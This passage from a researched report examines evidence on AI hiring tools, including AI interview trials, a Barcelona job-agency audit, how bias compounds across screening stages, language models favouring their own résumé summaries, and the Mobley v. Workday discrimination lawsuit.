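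The experiment also can't measure how many good applicants recruiters rejected because of the report. Suppose a capable engineer misunderstands two questions and gets a Junior rating. If the recruiter chooses someone else as a result, the engineer never meets the hiring manager, so the pass rate doesn't reflect the mistake.

### Few candidates and perhaps eight recruiters

The result is fragile because there were so few finalists. If two fewer of the 63 candidates had passed, the difference would no longer be statistically significant in a simple comparison.

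The recruiters may be a bigger weakness. Aka and colleagues don't say how many there were, but the most applicants any recruiter reviewed was 266, which is the size of the no-report group for the front-end job. If one recruiter handled each group for each job, at most eight people made all the choices. The recruiters came from a pool available on the platform, and the paper doesn't describe randomly assigning them to see the report or not. If those who got it were better judges of engineers, their candidates would have passed more often anyway. The researchers' significance test reshuffled candidates, not recruiters, so it doesn't account for differences between recruiters. Still, better judgement alone would not easily explain why recruiters with the report accepted lower résumé scores and chose so many more people with high AI ratings.

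The AI interview and the hiring manager's interview probably cover similar ground, so the report may also be better at predicting who passes the second interview than who does the job well.

The benefit may be smaller for senior staff. Aka and colleagues used past records from 183 roles to predict who would pass the final interview. When comparing a junior candidate who passed with one who failed, their model ranked the successful one higher 62% of the time without the AI ratings and 79% of the time with them. For other roles, the ratings raised this from 78% to 86%. They therefore think their experiments, which cover junior technical jobs, show the upper end of what an AI interview can do.

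Two of the four researchers work at micro1, which sells the product under test. One of them, Ali Ansari, is the company's founder and chief executive, according to the byline of *How AI-powered recruitment defies expectations about inclusion and transparency* (Esposito and Ansari, 2025). It would therefore be valuable for outsiders to repeat the experiment with another vendor's reports.

### Making the AI interview a requirement

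The pipeline experiment used one vacancy for a junior front-end engineer, which attracted 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly sent 8,957 of them through the usual process, in which recruiters saw a résumé and a résumé score. The other 25,536 were first invited to an AI interview, and about 75% of them did not complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist those who dropped out, but in practice ignored them.

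Each process produced 35 finalists, of whom 19 passed with the AI interview (54%) and 12 without it (34%). The 20-point difference has a standard error of 11.8 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. Aka and colleagues marked it as significant at the 5% level in the first version of their paper, but the reshuffling test in the revision gives a p-value of 0.149.

This design compares two whole processes, so the report is only one possible cause of the difference. Finalists from the AI process had all been willing to spend up to 40 minutes on an interview, and had just practised answering questions on the skills the job required. Their recruiters also saw a "pass" label, and could concentrate on the 287 people who had earned it instead of searching through thousands of résumés. Even if the report contained no useful information, the pass rate would rise if keen applicants were more likely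 both to finish the AI interview and to prepare for the next one. An employer can use the result to decide whether to adopt the whole process, but not to learn how well recruiters use the report.

It's unclear what the recruiters saw. In the paper's first version, recruiters in the AI process saw the report in place of the résumé score, and micro1's own summary of Aka and colleagues also describes recruiters using only the report. In the revision, they saw both. If the first version is right, the experiment replaced one tool with another, whereas the report experiment added a tool.

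The researchers also estimate that the larger pool of candidates in the AI process could explain at most 4.5 of the 20 points. Even this is probably too high, because it counts all 25,536 people invited. The recruiters looked only at the about 6,400 who had completed the interview, fewer than the 8,957 in the usual process.

### Who drops out

Whether an applicant completes the AI interview is informative, regardless of what the report contains. Five months later, the researchers checked a sample of LinkedIn profiles and found that 22.4% of the people who had completed the interview had a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who had not. Among those who completed the interview but failed it, the figure was 21.1%. Aka and colleagues suggest that people who finish are more serious about finding work. Measured characteristics such as education, experience and gender explained less than 1% of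 the variation in who dropped out.

The 75% figure includes people who would have ignored any further request, as well as those the interview drove away. Avery and colleagues separated the two groups by randomly assigning technology applicants to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. When they were asked to do a live online interview, 68% took part, but only 40% finished a recorded interview with no interviewer present. Telling applicants that AI would score the recording, instead of a person, lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be chance.

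The recorded interviews also put off well-qualified people. Among applicants with a degree, 87% clicked the link but 41% completed an interview. Women were five points less likely than men to finish. These applicants were speaking to a camera, while micro1's software holds a conversation, so its effects could differ. But an employer can't assume it would have rejected the applicants who drop out.

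Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants in the pipeline experiment spent about 4,170 hours on AI interviews, or 53 hours for every hour of recruiters' time saved.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a system in which AI conducted interviews but people rated the applicants, whereas at micro1 the software did both. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one by a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and a standardised test of language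 and analytical skills, and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to last a month. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and ten more people starting. The share of people with offers who went on to start also rose, which suggests that recruiters hadn't just lowered their standards. They could have done so, because the firm has a steady supply of vacancies and they make an offer to anyone they think is good enough, but then the share should have fallen.

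Among everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started work, people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. The gain came from more of them starting, since about 82% of starters in each group were still there after a month. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, wrongly applies the 6% only to people who started. A later version of the study, by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

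Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered more useful information because it was more consistent. It covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of those led by recruiters. This was partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early after learning that the applicant didn't meet a requirement.

Recruiters' offers were less closely tied to the interview score when the AI had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to a recruitment office, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when the recruiter had conducted the interview, but only 4.4 points when the AI had. The language test mattered more after an AI interview (13.6 points against 10.8). This may be a mild form of algorithm aversion. Recruiters may also have learned things by speaking to applicants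 that a three-point score didn't capture, and they would have lacked that knowledge if a colleague had conducted the interview too.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because recruiters never judged an interview that another person had conducted. It also can't rule out that some of the improvement in hiring came from having someone other than the interviewer decide, which an employer could arrange without AI.

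In other respects, this trial is much stronger evidence than the micro1 experiments. It followed people into the job. Its 131 recruiters also judged both kinds of interview, so differences in their ability can't easily explain the result. Among the 61 who had judged at least 25 applicants of each kind, 69% made offers more often after AI interviews. But in a survey after the trial, only 15% of the firm's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 61% expected them to be of lower quality. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm, PSG, which is its parent group's recruiting subsidiary.

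The AI also did not save time overall. It reached applicants sooner, but for people interviewed remotely who later started work, the median wait from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a human one.

Few applicants objected to the AI. About 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and 78% of those who made a choice picked it over a person. Applicants in this trial faced an interview either way, and a full interview lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. So micro1's high drop-out rate seems more likely to be due to the length of its interview than to a dislike of talking to software.

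Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so an employer can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same trial. In the model, an employer that takes the choice into account without telling applicants makes better hires, but weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

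## Why one tool's effect is hard to separate

Aka and colleagues could measure the effect of one report because they changed that report and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. Ordinary hiring records don't allow this because several tools and people act on the same applicants in turn, each sees only the applicants that earlier ones let through, and employers often keep no record of what happened at each step.

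### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, tried to follow candidates through every stage at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Its analysts use TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to search registered job seekers for candidates to fill employers' vacancies. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

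| Stage | Who decides | Gap in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | No documented check of its requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | No way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The search terms |
| 4. The platform searches | TalentClue, with the analyst's filters | Which filters the analyst used |
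| 5. The platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Most outcomes |

Suppose a qualified architect is missing from a shortlist. The employer may have asked for experience she didn't need, the analyst may have typed a job title she doesn't use, or the platform may have ranked her too low. TalentClue also lets analysts filter by sex and age, so an analyst could have excluded all women without leaving a trace. The vendor keeps its matching method secret, so neither the agency nor Galdón-Clavell could find out whether the platform uses a trained model or just matches keywords.

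Overall, women and men seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women were less likely than men to reach the shortlist for full-time and better-paid jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
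| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gap was larger still in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched with vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so analysts shortlisted women at less than half the rate of men. In healthcare, women's share rose between the two stages. Most sectors showed no significant change.

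The reassuring overall result relies on hiring records, which are the weakest because the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes once an employer has the shortlist. The salary results must also leave out many records that had no salary, because analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall but no more than 9.45% in any salary band. Men in the omitted records must have been shortlisted at a higher rate.

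Some of the other findings are too uncertain to interpret. The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, or ten of 285 records. Galdón-Clavell also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but gives that group's size as 242. One person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

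Galdón-Clavell concludes that the available data can't show how much the mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices each contributed to the gaps. The data don't include candidates' skills or work experience, and 24% of records lack gender. Galdón-Clavell does rule out candidates' preferences as a cause of the full-time gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. But preferences could still affect the gap if profiles state what hours people want, because a sensible analyst would take that into account.

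The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. Overall rates fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which would shrink the gap even if analysts treated women no better. But these figures suggest the impact ratio also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9. Nobody documented a change to the platform or a deliberate attempt to help women. New analysts, different vacancies or an unannounced update could each explain the improvement.

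### How small differences multiply

Better records would have helped in Barcelona, but even perfect records would leave some of the difficulty. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and three tools screen them in turn.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Pass the first tool | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 0.9 |
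| Pass the second tool | 2,000 (40%) | 1,620 (36%) | 0.9 |
| Pass the third tool | 1,000 (50%) | 729 (45%) | 0.9 |

Each tool comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline as a whole fails it, with an impact ratio of 0.729. If the tools come from three vendors, each vendor can truthfully say that its product passed.

It is hard to say how much of the final gap the first tool causes. If the employer corrects only that tool, 810 people from group B get through instead of 729, a gain of 81. But if the employer starts with three fair tools and replaces the first with the biased one, the number falls from 1,000 to 900, a loss of 100. The effect is smaller in the first case because the other two tools are still biased and reject some of the people the corrected tool lets through.

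For the same reason, the separate effects don't add up to the total. Correcting any one tool lets 81 more people through, so the three separate gains sum to 243. Correcting all three together lets 271 more through. The other 28 people get through only if the employer corrects more than one tool.

Stage-by-stage selection rates always multiply in this way, provided that each rate covers the people who reached that stage. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) ask whether the same is true of equal opportunity, a fairness standard under which qualified members of each group have the same chance of selection. They prove that the ratios still multiply if fairness at every stage is measured among people qualified for the final job.

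Early stages often use a different standard. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 80 in the first group and 50 in the second have a well-written résumé, perhaps because fewer people in the second group had help writing one. A screening tool passes every well-written résumé, regardless of group. The hiring manager then hires half of the people who pass, also regardless of group, which means 40 from the first group and 25 from the second. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet qualified people in the second group are only 62.5% as likely to be hired as those in the first.

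The number of hires also can't show at which stage a company treated groups differently. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and ten from a minority apply, and a company interviews 20 and hires two. If the company treats the groups equally at both stages, it hires 0.2 minority candidates on average. If it triples the minority's chance of success relative to the majority's at either stage, and treats the groups equally at the other, the average rises to 0.5. If it favours the minority at one stage and the majority equally strongly at the other, the average is again 0.2.

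### When two tools reject the same people

Two tools can also hide each other's effects. Suppose 100 people apply, and two tools each reject the same 30, perhaps because both read faulty records from the same résumé parser. If the employer switches off one tool, 70 people still get through. The same number get through if it switches off only the other tool. In each test, the tool appears to make no difference, but if the employer switches off both, all 100 people get through.

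If the employer adds a third tool that rejects ten other people, 60 get through when all three are on. Switching off the first or second tool alone restores nobody, and switching off the third restores ten people. These tests account for only ten of the 40 rejections. The employer will find the other 30 only by switching off the first two tools together, and it may not know in advance to try that pair.

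A full test therefore has to cover every combination of the three tools. Each can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Every extra tool doubles the number, so seven tools would need 128.

An employer can test all eight combinations of the three tools without needing eight times as many applicants. If it randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each combination, it can estimate the first tool's average effect by comparing the 4,000 who faced that tool with the 4,000 who didn't. It can use the same 8,000 applicants to study the other two tools.

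Measuring whether one tool's effect depends on another tool being on is harder than measuring its average effect. It requires comparing four groups of 2,000, and the margin of error is twice as large, so the employer would need four times as many applicants for the same precision. The average alone can mislead. In the example, the first tool adds 30 rejections when the second is off and none when it is on, so its average effect of 15 is wrong for both situations.

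Hiring also leaves few people to compare at the end. Aka and colleagues had only 70 finalists in their pipeline experiment, so splitting them across eight combinations would have left about nine in each. Some combinations are impossible, since recruiters can't read a report on an AI interview that never took place.

### Later stages see only survivors

Even good records may not be enough for an employer to work out what would happen without a tool, unless it runs an experiment. Each later stage has data only on the people who reached it, just as employers have performance records only for the people they hired.

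*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, a study of 799,108 applicants to 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies, had this problem because hiring managers had judged only about 15% of the applicants. To estimate how managers would have judged the rest, the researchers gave more weight to people who had passed the first screen despite being unlikely to. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of passing counts ten times, to represent themselves and nine similar people who didn't pass. This method requires some inconsistency in the screening. If software rejects everyone who scores below 50, managers never judge anyone with such a score, so weighting can't be used to estimate how they would have judged those applicants.

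The people who pass an earlier stage can also make a later stage look biased when it isn't. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of two groups that pass a test equally often. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing. In the second, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to pass, so the average is also 75%. If people take the test twice and need to pass only once, 93.75% of the first group pass, compared with 87.5% of the second.

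In a hiring pipeline, applicants usually have to pass every test, which reverses the result. In the uniform group, 56.25% pass both tests, compared with 62.5% of the mixed group. The first test removes many of the mixed group's weaker members, so those who remain pass the second test 83% of the time, while the remaining members of the uniform group still pass 75% of the time. An auditor would calculate an impact ratio of 1 at the first stage and 0.9 at the second, even though both stages use the same test.

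Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair, and can be fair even when its parts seem unfair. They conclude that testing the parts separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair. This goes further than the usual warning that component tests can miss problems, because a tool that fails its own test may be compensating for another tool.

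### A writing tool and a screening tool

A tool's effect can also depend on software that the employer doesn't control. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested what happens when applicants write résumés with language models and employers also use language models to choose between résumés.

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. They removed each one's opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then chose the stronger of the two summaries of the same person, without seeing the rest of the résumé. The researchers varied the order of the summaries and told the models to write ones of typical length, since models tend to prefer longer answers.

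The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries, even after the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in writing style and content. The bias, which is how often a model would choose its own summary minus how often it would choose the human one, ranged from 67% to 82%. At 82%, a model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. Smaller models showed much less bias, and the smallest showed none.

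Style measures can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so 18 people also compared summaries without knowing who had written them. Three large models still tended to choose their own summary over the human one when people had judged the human one better. This check was small, since each person judged only 30 pairs.

The results are weaker when a model compares its own summaries with another model's. With the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's. When the researchers used people's judgements to measure quality, no model showed a significant preference for itself over another model. The models may therefore prefer AI-written text in general. The researchers didn't ask one model to compare another model's summary with a human's, which would have tested this.

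A screening model's bias towards AI-written résumés affects hiring only when some applicants use AI to write theirs and the employer uses the model to screen them. An employer that tests the model only on old, human-written résumés will miss the bias. Impact ratios for gender and race may miss it too, because the people who lose out are those who write their own résumés or, perhaps, use a model whose writing the screening model doesn't favour.

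To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers ran a simulation for 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés, which included a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen. If these are relative differences, the AI versions would take about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two if the model had no preference. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, so the advantage may be larger. No recruiter took part, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

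The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and a large Llama model's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one reduced the bias further, to 30% and 23%. Replacing the small models' votes with coin tosses would have halved the original bias, to about 41% and 40%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from adding random votes, which would also make the panel worse at recognising a better résumé.

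### Balanced shortlists and the hiring manager

Some companies try to hire more women by having an algorithm shortlist equal numbers of women and men. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* finds that this achieves less when the algorithm and the hiring manager value the same things.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and ability is distributed the same way in both groups. An algorithm shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women. That is the top 14% of the men but the top 33% of the women, so the shortlisted women are weaker on average by the algorithm's standard. If the manager hires ten people by the same standard, about seven will be men and three will be women, as if the shortlist had not been balanced. If the manager's standard is unrelated to the algorithm's, about half the hires will be women. Most managers fall between these two cases.

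The researchers trained one model to predict from a résumé whether a recruiter would shortlist someone, and another to predict whether the hiring manager would pass them at the first interview. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.45 for engineering and technical jobs and 0.40 for human resources jobs.

The researchers then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs where most applicants were men:

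| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The balanced shortlist still helps, since without it women's share would have stayed at 31%. At the interview stage, women's share falls from 50% to 41%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.69. For engineering jobs the ratio is 0.56. The simulated managers judge men and women by the same standard, and the gap arises because the algorithm went further down the list of women than the list of men to fill half the shortlist with women. Anyone who looks only at the interview stage would probably blame the manager for the gap.

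These estimates may be too pessimistic. Both models predict decisions from the same résumés, whereas real managers also respond to what candidates say in an interview. The model of the managers was also not very accurate, ranking a candidate who passed above one who failed only 68% of the time. Real managers may therefore agree with the screening algorithm less than the two models agree with each other, which would make balanced shortlists more effective than estimated.

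As a remedy, the researchers propose an algorithm that complements the manager. It still shortlists equal numbers of women and men, but selects them so that both groups have similar predicted scores from the manager. In the simulations, this led to more women being hired than any other method did. The loss in quality was small, especially when the screening and the managers were not very accurate. However, the quality scores were artificial because the companies' data did not include job performance. The researchers also assumed that managers wouldn't change how they judge women after learning that the shortlist was balanced.

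The simulations also included a more familiar rule, under which women and men pass the screen at equal rates. This rule slightly worsened the gender balance because recruiters at these companies had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men. An employer could therefore hire fewer women as a result of making its screening stage fairer by this measure.

An applicant's chance of being hired also depends on who else is on the shortlist. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages are enough to produce extreme unfairness between similar people, even if each stage is fair to the people it evaluates. Suppose software gives two equally good applicants the same chance of being shortlisted, but always lists one of them alongside a star candidate. A manager who picks the best person each time will never hire that applicant. Checking how often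 the software shortlists each person would not reveal the problem. Dwork and colleagues suggest designing the first stage to remain fair under a range of later decisions, so that an employer can change those decisions without rebuilding the pipeline. They also note that a later decision-maker may not know that software screened the résumés.

### Several vendors and no complete view

All these calculations require seeing what each tool did, which Sharma and Molamohammadi argue nobody can do in practice. Vendors protect their algorithms as trade secrets, employers set their own cut-offs, and job platforms may hold applicant data they have no duty to share.

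The vendors may also mean different things by "fair". One might build a parser that ignores gender, while another adjusts its ranking to select women and men at equal rates. The employer might then choose a cut-off to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that each party can claim to have met its own standard even if the combined system meets none of them.

Tools also change while employers are using them. In a fictional example from Sharma and Molamohammadi, an employer rents a screening platform whose matching model comes from a separate company. Eighteen months into the contract, the platform's vendor buys that company, and the model in use no longer matches the one described in the fairness documents. A recruiter then notices that the system is rejecting too many people from certain groups. Nobody can tell whether the problem began before the takeover, resulted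 from it, or comes from how the new model interacts with the employer's cut-off.

A before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because the vendor may have updated the model in the same month that the employer raised its cut-off or layoffs elsewhere changed who was applying.

Sharma and Molamohammadi also claim that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated, which seems too strong. If vendors and employers shared their data and old versions of their models, an outside auditor could examine much of the pipeline. The difficulty is that they have little reason to cooperate. Even though Barcelona Activa used only one platform, its auditor couldn't learn how the matching worked.

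### Logs, audits and trials

The easiest remedy is to keep a log of every stage. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording which version of a tool assessed each applicant, what cut-off applied, when the vendor updated the software and when someone overrode the tool. For an agency like Barcelona Activa, Galdón-Clavell would add the analyst's search terms. The log also needs to include the applicants rejected at each stage. With this log, an employer could see that group B falls behind by the same proportion at each of three stages, but not whether any of those differences is justified.

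Logs become much more useful if the employer also has each tool score every applicant, including those an earlier tool rejected, without acting on the extra scores. In the example of two overlapping tools, the extra scores would show that both reject the same 30 people. With three tools, the employer could work out the results of all eight combinations from one set of applicants. Vendors can do this with past applicants if they keep old versions of their models, much as pymetrics ran 939 people through 495 of its models. The method works only for software that scores each applicant separately. A recruiter who sees a different list may judge the same person differently, and can't forget having read an application.

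An audit of the whole pipeline, comparing the people who applied with those who were hired, would reveal the ratio of 0.729 that three separate audits miss. But biases in opposite directions can cancel out, and Barcelona Activa's overall figures didn't show the large differences between types of job, so auditors also need to examine each stage and each kind of vacancy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends starting with the parser and checking whether it loses more information from some document styles or languages than from others.

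Galdón-Clavell argues that employers should monitor their pipelines continuously, because audits in 2017 and 2022 would have reached very different conclusions. The Barcelona data support this, although Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that carries out audits and would probably benefit from the extra demand. Monitoring detects changes but does not identify their causes. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least quarterly, but acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their proposals work.

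Only a randomised trial can reliably show how a tool changes people's decisions, and its result applies to the hiring pipeline where it was run. If an employer randomly hides one score from recruiters and finds no difference in their decisions, the score may be useless, or recruiters may be getting the same information from another tool. The result may also stop applying when a vendor updates its software.

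This is less of a problem for many employers, because to decide whether to keep paying for a ranking tool, they only need to know what would happen if they removed it and kept everything else. A trial with two groups can measure that. It can't show how much of a demographic group's disadvantage the tool is responsible for, which matters more to a rejected applicant trying to prove discrimination in court. If two tools would each have rejected that applicant, removing only one would have changed nothing, and both vendors could say their product made no difference.

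## The Workday lawsuit and the question of who decided

Rejected applicants who think hiring software discriminated against them have to show a court what the software did, usually without having seen its scores or the recruiter's screen. *Mobley v. Workday* is among the most closely watched American cases of this kind. Since the case began in February 2023, a federal court in California has ruled on which claims can go ahead, but it has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

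### More than 100 rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to post jobs, collect applications and manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use it and been rejected every time. HR Dive reports that the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that nobody had read his applications.

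A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. If three in 100 applications lead to an interview, as Greenhouse found, someone with average chances who applies for 100 jobs has about a 5% chance of getting no interviews (0.97¹⁰⁰). If biased software cut the chance of each interview by 30%, the chance of getting none would rise to 12%. Mobley's experience is consistent with bias, but so many people apply through Workday that some would have the same experience even if the software were unbiased.

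In a 2025 brief, Workday also said that Mobley could document or recall only 20 of the applications and had sometimes left relevant experience off his résumé. It added that another plaintiff had found a job at Target after applying through Workday.

Judge Rita Lin did not have to settle these points when Workday asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim.

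### When a vendor acts as the employer's agent

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but US job discrimination law also covers employment agencies and treats an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024, Lin decided that Workday could plausibly be an agent but was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact (the courts' term for adverse impact), which do not require proof of intent.

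In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin returned to her earlier reasoning about liability. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't liable. Workday wouldn't be either if its software only applied criteria that employers had chosen. But Mobley alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If employers had handed that part of hiring to Workday, it could be liable as their agent.

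Under this test, a vendor can be liable even if a person makes the final choice. A knockout question about the right to work is like the spreadsheet, because the employer sets the rule. But if a model rates an applicant a poor match, the vendor could be an agent, even if a recruiter sees the rating and sends the rejection.

### Two accounts of the same rejection

Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools "determine whether an employer should accept or reject an application" and that, in many cases, applicants can advance only if they get past the algorithms. It quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In a later motion, the plaintiffs blamed the tools for "any systematic disparate impact in the scoring of applicants", HR Dive reported.

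Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on its latest court filings. In its 2025 brief, Workday said that customers can switch its AI features on or off, or ignore them, and can read every application they receive. Customers can also set rules that involve no AI, such as automatically rejecting anyone who is unwilling to relocate. The "automatic" rejections on the website could come from rules like this.

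The plaintiffs also allege that the tools use pymetrics, the game-based assessments that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday denies using pymetrics, though it says customers can connect other companies' assessments to its software.

Candidate Skills Match, one of the features in dispute, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications and the software rates 150 of them "strong". The recruiter reads those 150 and rejects the other 850 in one batch. Workday could truthfully say that the recruiter rejected the 850 applicants and could have read every application, even though no employer considered them. Lin's test would probably favour a rejected applicant, because the employer let the ratings determine whose applications the recruiter read.

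### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, a joint lawsuit that people must choose to join. It is open to applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. An applicant rated "low" could therefore join even if a recruiter made the decision, but an applicant excluded only by the employer's own rule could not.

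Workday objected that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in this period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) repeats the 1.1 billion figure as a measure of the case's scale. But the figure seems to cover every rejection on the platform, including those by recruiters who had no AI features switched on. Lin pointed out that the figure did not account for the limits on who could join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

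Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

By then the plaintiffs had added claims under California's job discrimination law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let these claims proceed even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability under this law depends on its customers' liability. An agent is directly liable for its own part in the screening, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove first that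 a particular employer broke the law, but they still have to prove that the screening discriminated.

In the same ruling, Lin allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by picking up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She threw out an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both claims without the court's permission.

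The plaintiffs now want to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability. A class, unlike the collective, can include people who have not signed up. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue, but only separately.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

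To win their age discrimination claim, the plaintiffs must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on people over 40. Workday could still defend itself by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as a skill the job required.

Lin's 2025 ruling centered on whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations. To have the court stop the practice, an applicant needs to show only that it forced them to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Their qualifications may matter if they want compensation. How closely recruiters followed the software may therefore matter more to how much Workday has to pay than to whether it is liable.

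Workday counters that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. The features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

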